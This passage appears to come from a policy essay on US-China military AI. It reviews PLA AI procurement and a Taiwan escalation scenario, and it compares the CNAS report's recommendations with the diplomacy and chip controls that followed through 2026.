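Suppose China blockades Taiwan and American warships approach. PLA software identifies the satellite links that supply the ships with targeting data, and Chinese jammers start to disrupt them. Beijing means this as a warning, but the American commander can't tell whether it is the start of an attack. The ships' long-range missiles will be much less useful without the links, so the commander asks Washington for permission to strike the jammers on the Chinese coast while there is still time. Chinese surveillance detects the preparations, which gives the PLA a reason to fire at the ships first, even though neither government wanted a war. People could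 make all these mistakes without AI, but AI would let the PLA disrupt more links at once and leave both governments less time to talk.

Probasco and colleagues found evidence of China's interest in disrupting communications: requests for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite signals, and for a library of jamming algorithms. Some Chinese specialists in Bresnick's study thought that fast cyberattacks, which no country can fully prevent, could start or escalate a war. Some also worried about attacks on nuclear command systems.

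Stokes's expectation about strategic decisions is harder to assess. The PLA has asked for software that would inform such decisions, which suggests less hesitation than he expected. But software that forecasts unrest abroad does much less than software that decides how China should respond, and there is no public evidence that Chinese leaders rely on either kind.

### Incremental now, revolutionary later

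The CNAS report predicted that most changes from AI would be "incremental and narrow" in the near and middle term, but that some could later be "revolutionary and general," in a passage the South China Morning Post quoted when the report came out. Stokes gives the example of air combat, where uncrewed aircraft that accompany a piloted fighter improve on what the pilot could do alone, but a complete change would probably require aircraft that fight without any pilot.

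He also gave reasons why the PLA might fall short. For years it could copy or steal foreign weapons, but intelligentization requires it to invent new ones, and the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. It lacks skilled people, its bureaucracies protect their own authority, and corruption has reportedly damaged parts of its missile force. Maintaining its many new ships and aircraft as they age may also divert money from AI.

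The articles in Bresnick's study broadly support this caution. Their authors complained that the PLA still kept some of its data on paper, had weak sensors and communications, and lacked proper standards for testing AI. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training its systems. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. Some of their criticisms are out of date, especially the claim that AI cannot reason, because they wrote before most of the recent progress in language models. But better models do not solve the shortage of combat data, and Wang and colleagues found PLA researchers still struggling with it in 2024 and 2025.

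The prediction of incremental change looks right so far. In the publications they reviewed, Wang and colleagues found many accounts of PLA units using AI for logistics, education and simulated training, but only conceptual discussion of faster battlefield decisions and cooperation between AI systems. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied were for small projects, often due within three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. Small projects may still matter, though. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports the researchers' view that Beijing is betting on modest gains adding up over time, which is how the pathway through the military balance is supposed to work.

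Other parts of the 2023–2024 analysis are now dated. CNAS wrote that the major advances in AI were largely confined to civilian life, but Probasco and colleagues can now point to American, Israeli and Ukrainian systems that support military decisions. Stokes thought the PLA's Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, controlled most of the PLA's AI development and might not want to share it. China dissolved that force in April 2024, less than three months after he testified, and divided its work among three new ones, though these could guard their work just as closely.

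Stokes was unsure whether Chinese leaders would distrust AI because they could not fully control it, or prefer it to officers whom they trusted even less. The procurement requests somewhat support the second possibility, since Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision software partly to make up for weak officers. It is too early to judge the prediction of revolutionary change. Public documents also cannot rule out the "strategic surprise" that CNAS feared if China made a breakthrough in secret.

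The studies' findings also seem to differ on whether Chinese specialists worry about escalation. Most of the writers whom Bresnick cites thought that AI and other new technologies could undermine strategic stability, for instance by encouraging preemptive strikes. Wang and colleagues found little about escalation in the PLA publications they reviewed. Much of the difference probably comes from the sources they used. Bresnick searched for articles that mentioned AI together with terms such as "deterrence," "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability," and he included civilian academics. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on engineering journals, whose authors have little reason to discuss how wars start. They add that the PLA may confine such a sensitive subject to classified journals or leave it to civilian experts. Americans at conferences may therefore easily find Chinese scholars who fear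 escalation, though the officers who would use these systems in a crisis may think quite differently.

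## What the CNAS report told Washington to do, and what followed

Greene proposes one rule to address one danger, whereas the CNAS report describes many sources of danger and so offers many remedies, some of which work against each other. CNAS sorts the options into three kinds: limiting China's military AI while building America's own, managing American systems responsibly whatever China does, and using diplomacy to make war less likely. CNAS acknowledges that Washington had already acted in all three areas, and most of the report's nine recommendations are to continue or adjust existing efforts.

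Three of the nine recommendations are about competition. Washington should constrain China's progress in AI for military and repressive purposes, but "in a narrow way that avoids self-defeating steps." It should also keep American military AI at the cutting edge and make intelligence on China's military AI a priority. In his 2024 testimony, Stokes wanted the Pentagon to buy technology faster and sometimes to fund future systems at the expense of mature ones. He also wanted intelligence agencies to find out what data China could get to train its systems, including data Russia had collected in Ukraine and Syria.

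Two recommendations fall under responsible management. Washington should develop, spread and follow norms for military AI. It should also reduce risks that AI does not cause but could make worse through its speed and unpredictability.

The other four are diplomatic:

- work with allies and in multilateral institutions on military AI
- negotiate confidence-building measures on military AI with China
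- keep pursuing general crisis-management arrangements with Beijing despite setbacks
- make military AI a "fundamental pillar" of talks with China on nuclear weapons and strategic stability

### What the two sides could agree on

CNAS (2021) called fears of an AI arms race overblown because military spending on AI was still modest, but considered the risks real enough to justify confidence-building measures. Stokes suggests three early topics for talks with China.

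One proposal is a "risk hierarchy," in which the two governments would rank military uses of AI by how dangerous they are. Software that schedules aircraft repairs would presumably rank near the bottom, and software that advises on nuclear strikes near the top. Each government would learn what the other fears most, though the ranking itself would not restrict any use.

Another proposal is for the two militaries to exchange selected information about how they test their AI. The Pentagon might explain what trials a drone must pass before it enters service, without handing over the code. Chinese officers who knew about those trials might be more willing to believe that a stray drone had malfunctioned. But the information could also show them where the trials are weak, which is probably why Stokes wants to share only some of it.

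The last topic is how to carry out the principle of keeping humans in the loop for nuclear actions. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler, proposes that experts from both governments work out concretely what the principle means. Stokes and Remler also want the talks to cover conventional weapons. They ask what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous ship collides with another's.

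Preventing collisions may be the easiest place to start, because there is a precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their navies, such as keeping a safe distance and not simulating attacks. CNAS (2024) considers it promising to build on existing maritime and air safety rules in this way, and recommends amending agreements between the United States and China. A sailor can see whether a drone ship is keeping its distance without knowing anything about its software, so these rules avoid much of the verification problem in Greene's treaty. But the same study found that successful confidence-building measures have been rare.

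### Restricting China while negotiating with it

The report recommends that Washington hold back China's military AI while also seeking China's cooperation on it. Because these aims are in tension, it advises keeping the restrictions narrow and continuing to talk even when talks go badly. Stokes adds that Washington should expect only modest results.

Controls on AI are hard to keep "narrow." Stokes says that most innovation in AI comes from companies, and China's armed forces draw on civilian technology. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks out ships in satellite images. A control strict enough to hurt the PLA will therefore hurt many Chinese firms that have nothing to do with it. Stokes called the American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 "smart actions," but they applied to China's whole AI industry, and Beijing would probably not consider them narrow.

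Skeptics of the talks have good evidence that China uses dialogue as leverage. Beijing canceled several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A hotline that one side may switch off in anger is least reliable during a crisis, when both sides need it.

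Stokes and Remler also respond to critics who think diplomacy encourages Washington to accommodate Beijing, and to others who think any agreement would bind the United States more than China. They concede that China has a poor record of keeping agreements, citing the 2015 cybersecurity deal. But they argue that talks also let Washington deliver firm warnings, and that American diplomats can negotiate from an established policy without giving up any capability. They add that if China walks out or grandstands, Washington will look like the responsible party. That would help America's reputation but would not prevent an accident.

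A better reply is that the United States can learn something even from talks that fail. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to say little. On balance, the skeptics have shown why Washington shouldn't rely on a Chinese promise or concede much to get one, but not that talking is a mistake, because the United States would lose little if China ignored measures of the kind Stokes suggests.

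Chinese officials say they accept that military AI is dangerous. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that warns of strategic miscalculation and escalation. The two governments disagree more about terms. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would continue the AI dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity." He also wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Reciprocity is difficult to reconcile with export controls that only one side can impose.

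According to an article on China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation, both countries fear falling behind and spend more on arms because they lack mutual trust and effective channels of communication. If this is right, chip controls may increase the fear that the talks are meant to reduce. But the controls have not stopped the talks so far. Trump and Xi still met in November 2026, three days after Washington announced new controls.

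### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials first met for these talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president. He and Xi did, however, make their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November.

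Little happened for the next year and a half. According to Stokes and Remler, China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no further talks followed. Stokes and Scharre (2025) urged Washington to take up rules for military AI again, and suggested that the two presidents order their governments to work out how to implement and verify human control of nuclear weapons. Chow reports that Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety.

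The September meeting took place in two stages. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Xi then visited Washington. According to the American account quoted by Lonergan, the two leaders agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI), hold another exchange by November, and create a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that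 the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Military AI seems to have been at most a small part of this. The official accounts that Lonergan quotes mention risks, benefits, misuse and human control, but not weapons. The officials in charge on both sides deal mainly with trade and finance. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Stokes's proposal to exchange information on testing is similar, but it concerns systems that armies use rather than models that companies release.

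The incident channel is also still vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the next summit that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A call between finance officials might be enough if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, but military commanders would have the most need to talk if a Chinese drone fired on an American ship.

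Trump and Xi met again on November 19, in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described was much closer to what CNAS had wanted. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, so an understanding on conventional operations would be new.

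There are good reasons to be cautious about this understanding. China's account of the meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention the military. Bessent also alternates between "any military decisions" and "major" operations, which are very different commitments. Even the stricter version might allow an officer to order an attack and let a swarm of drones choose every target. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate exchange they had promised for November.

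On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Greene had wanted the same three countries to begin talks on his ban. Their statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, although the CNAS report had recommended making military AI central to this kind of diplomacy. Negotiators could still add it to the dialogue, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

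Lonergan describes the September agreements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since they do not limit either country's AI or provide for verification or enforcement. The same is true of the whole process. By that lower standard, the two governments have made real progress since 2023, but mostly on AI in general. They have promised a channel for incidents and accepted human control as a principle, but they have not yet written a rule for any particular weapon.

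### Norms for military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration by itself in February 2023, five months before the CNAS report. Under the declaration, states should test their military AI, train the people who use it, and be able to shut down systems that misbehave. The first version also included the American pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the version that other states endorsed that November left it out. Stokes counted 47 endorsing states in early 2024, and by May 2026 there were 54 besides the United States, according to Stokes and Remler, so most of the growth came in the first year. Neither China nor Russia has joined.

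The REAIM summits, which bring together governments, companies and researchers, have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action at The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed the final text, and that neither the United States nor China did.

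China's absence from these texts was always a weakness of the norms strategy, since the report is about risk between China and the United States. America's withdrawal is a bigger setback, because the report was written on the assumption that Washington would lead. The withdrawal fits the administration's general view. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global rules that he said could constrain AI. He appears willing to make promises to Xi that he would not make at a large conference. Such promises may suit the problem between the two countries quite well, but they leave other militaries with less guidance.

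### Chip controls and American military AI

American controls on advanced chips also predate the report, having begun in October 2022. Since then Washington has loosened them in one way and tightened them in another. The 2022 controls barred sales to China of the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. In November 2026 Bessent said that China could buy the H200, a somewhat better chip, with a license, though Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to develop their own chips.

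The Commerce Department's new restrictions of November 2026 extend to advanced chips in data centers abroad, AsiaOne reports. Chinese companies could rent time there on chips they were not allowed to import. Trump and Xi left AI chips and export controls, among other issues, unresolved at their summit, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

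The rule could slow Chinese AI companies that depend on rented chips. Its effect on the PLA is much less certain, because a program that recognizes submarines from sonar, for example, needs far less computing power than a leading language model. The rule would hurt the PLA mainly later and indirectly, if the PLA came to depend on commercial models that had fallen behind. The rule is therefore bold, but not narrow in the sense the report recommended. China's reluctance to buy even the chips it is allowed to buy suggests that controls could defeat themselves by giving Chinese firms a reason to do without American suppliers. Bessent thinks Chinese firms are many years behind.

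Washington has found it easier to build its own military AI. By early 2024, according to Stokes, it had a new Pentagon office for AI, the Replicator program for fielding drones quickly, and joint work with Australia, Britain and NATO. Two years later he and Remler wrote that American forces had used AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran. They regard this as an advantage over China's military, whose AI is untested in war. Chinese planners have presumably noticed, and may conclude that they need to hurry.

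The table compares the report's nine recommendations with events up to early December 2026. There is no public evidence that the report caused any of these events, and several of the policies predate it.

| Recommendation | What happened | How far met |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain China's military AI, narrowly | Washington allowed licensed H200 sales but restricted rented computing power | Partly; the controls also hit civilian firms |
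| Build American military AI | The Pentagon started new programs and used AI in combat | Largely |
| Develop and follow norms | The Political Declaration gained backers, then slowed | Partly |
| Work with allies and institutions | Joint projects with allies grew, but Washington stayed out of the 2026 REAIM text | Partly, and less than in 2024 |
| Negotiate confidence-building measures on military AI | The leaders agreed on an AI incident channel; Bessent announced an understanding on human involvement | Early steps |
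| Pursue general crisis management | The leaders agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications | Partly |
| Make military AI central to nuclear diplomacy | Biden and Xi made the Lima statement; the 2026 declaration with Russia omits AI | Barely |
| Reduce risks that AI could worsen | The United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks | Too early to judge |
| Prioritize intelligence on China's military AI | Any change is probably classified | Unknown |
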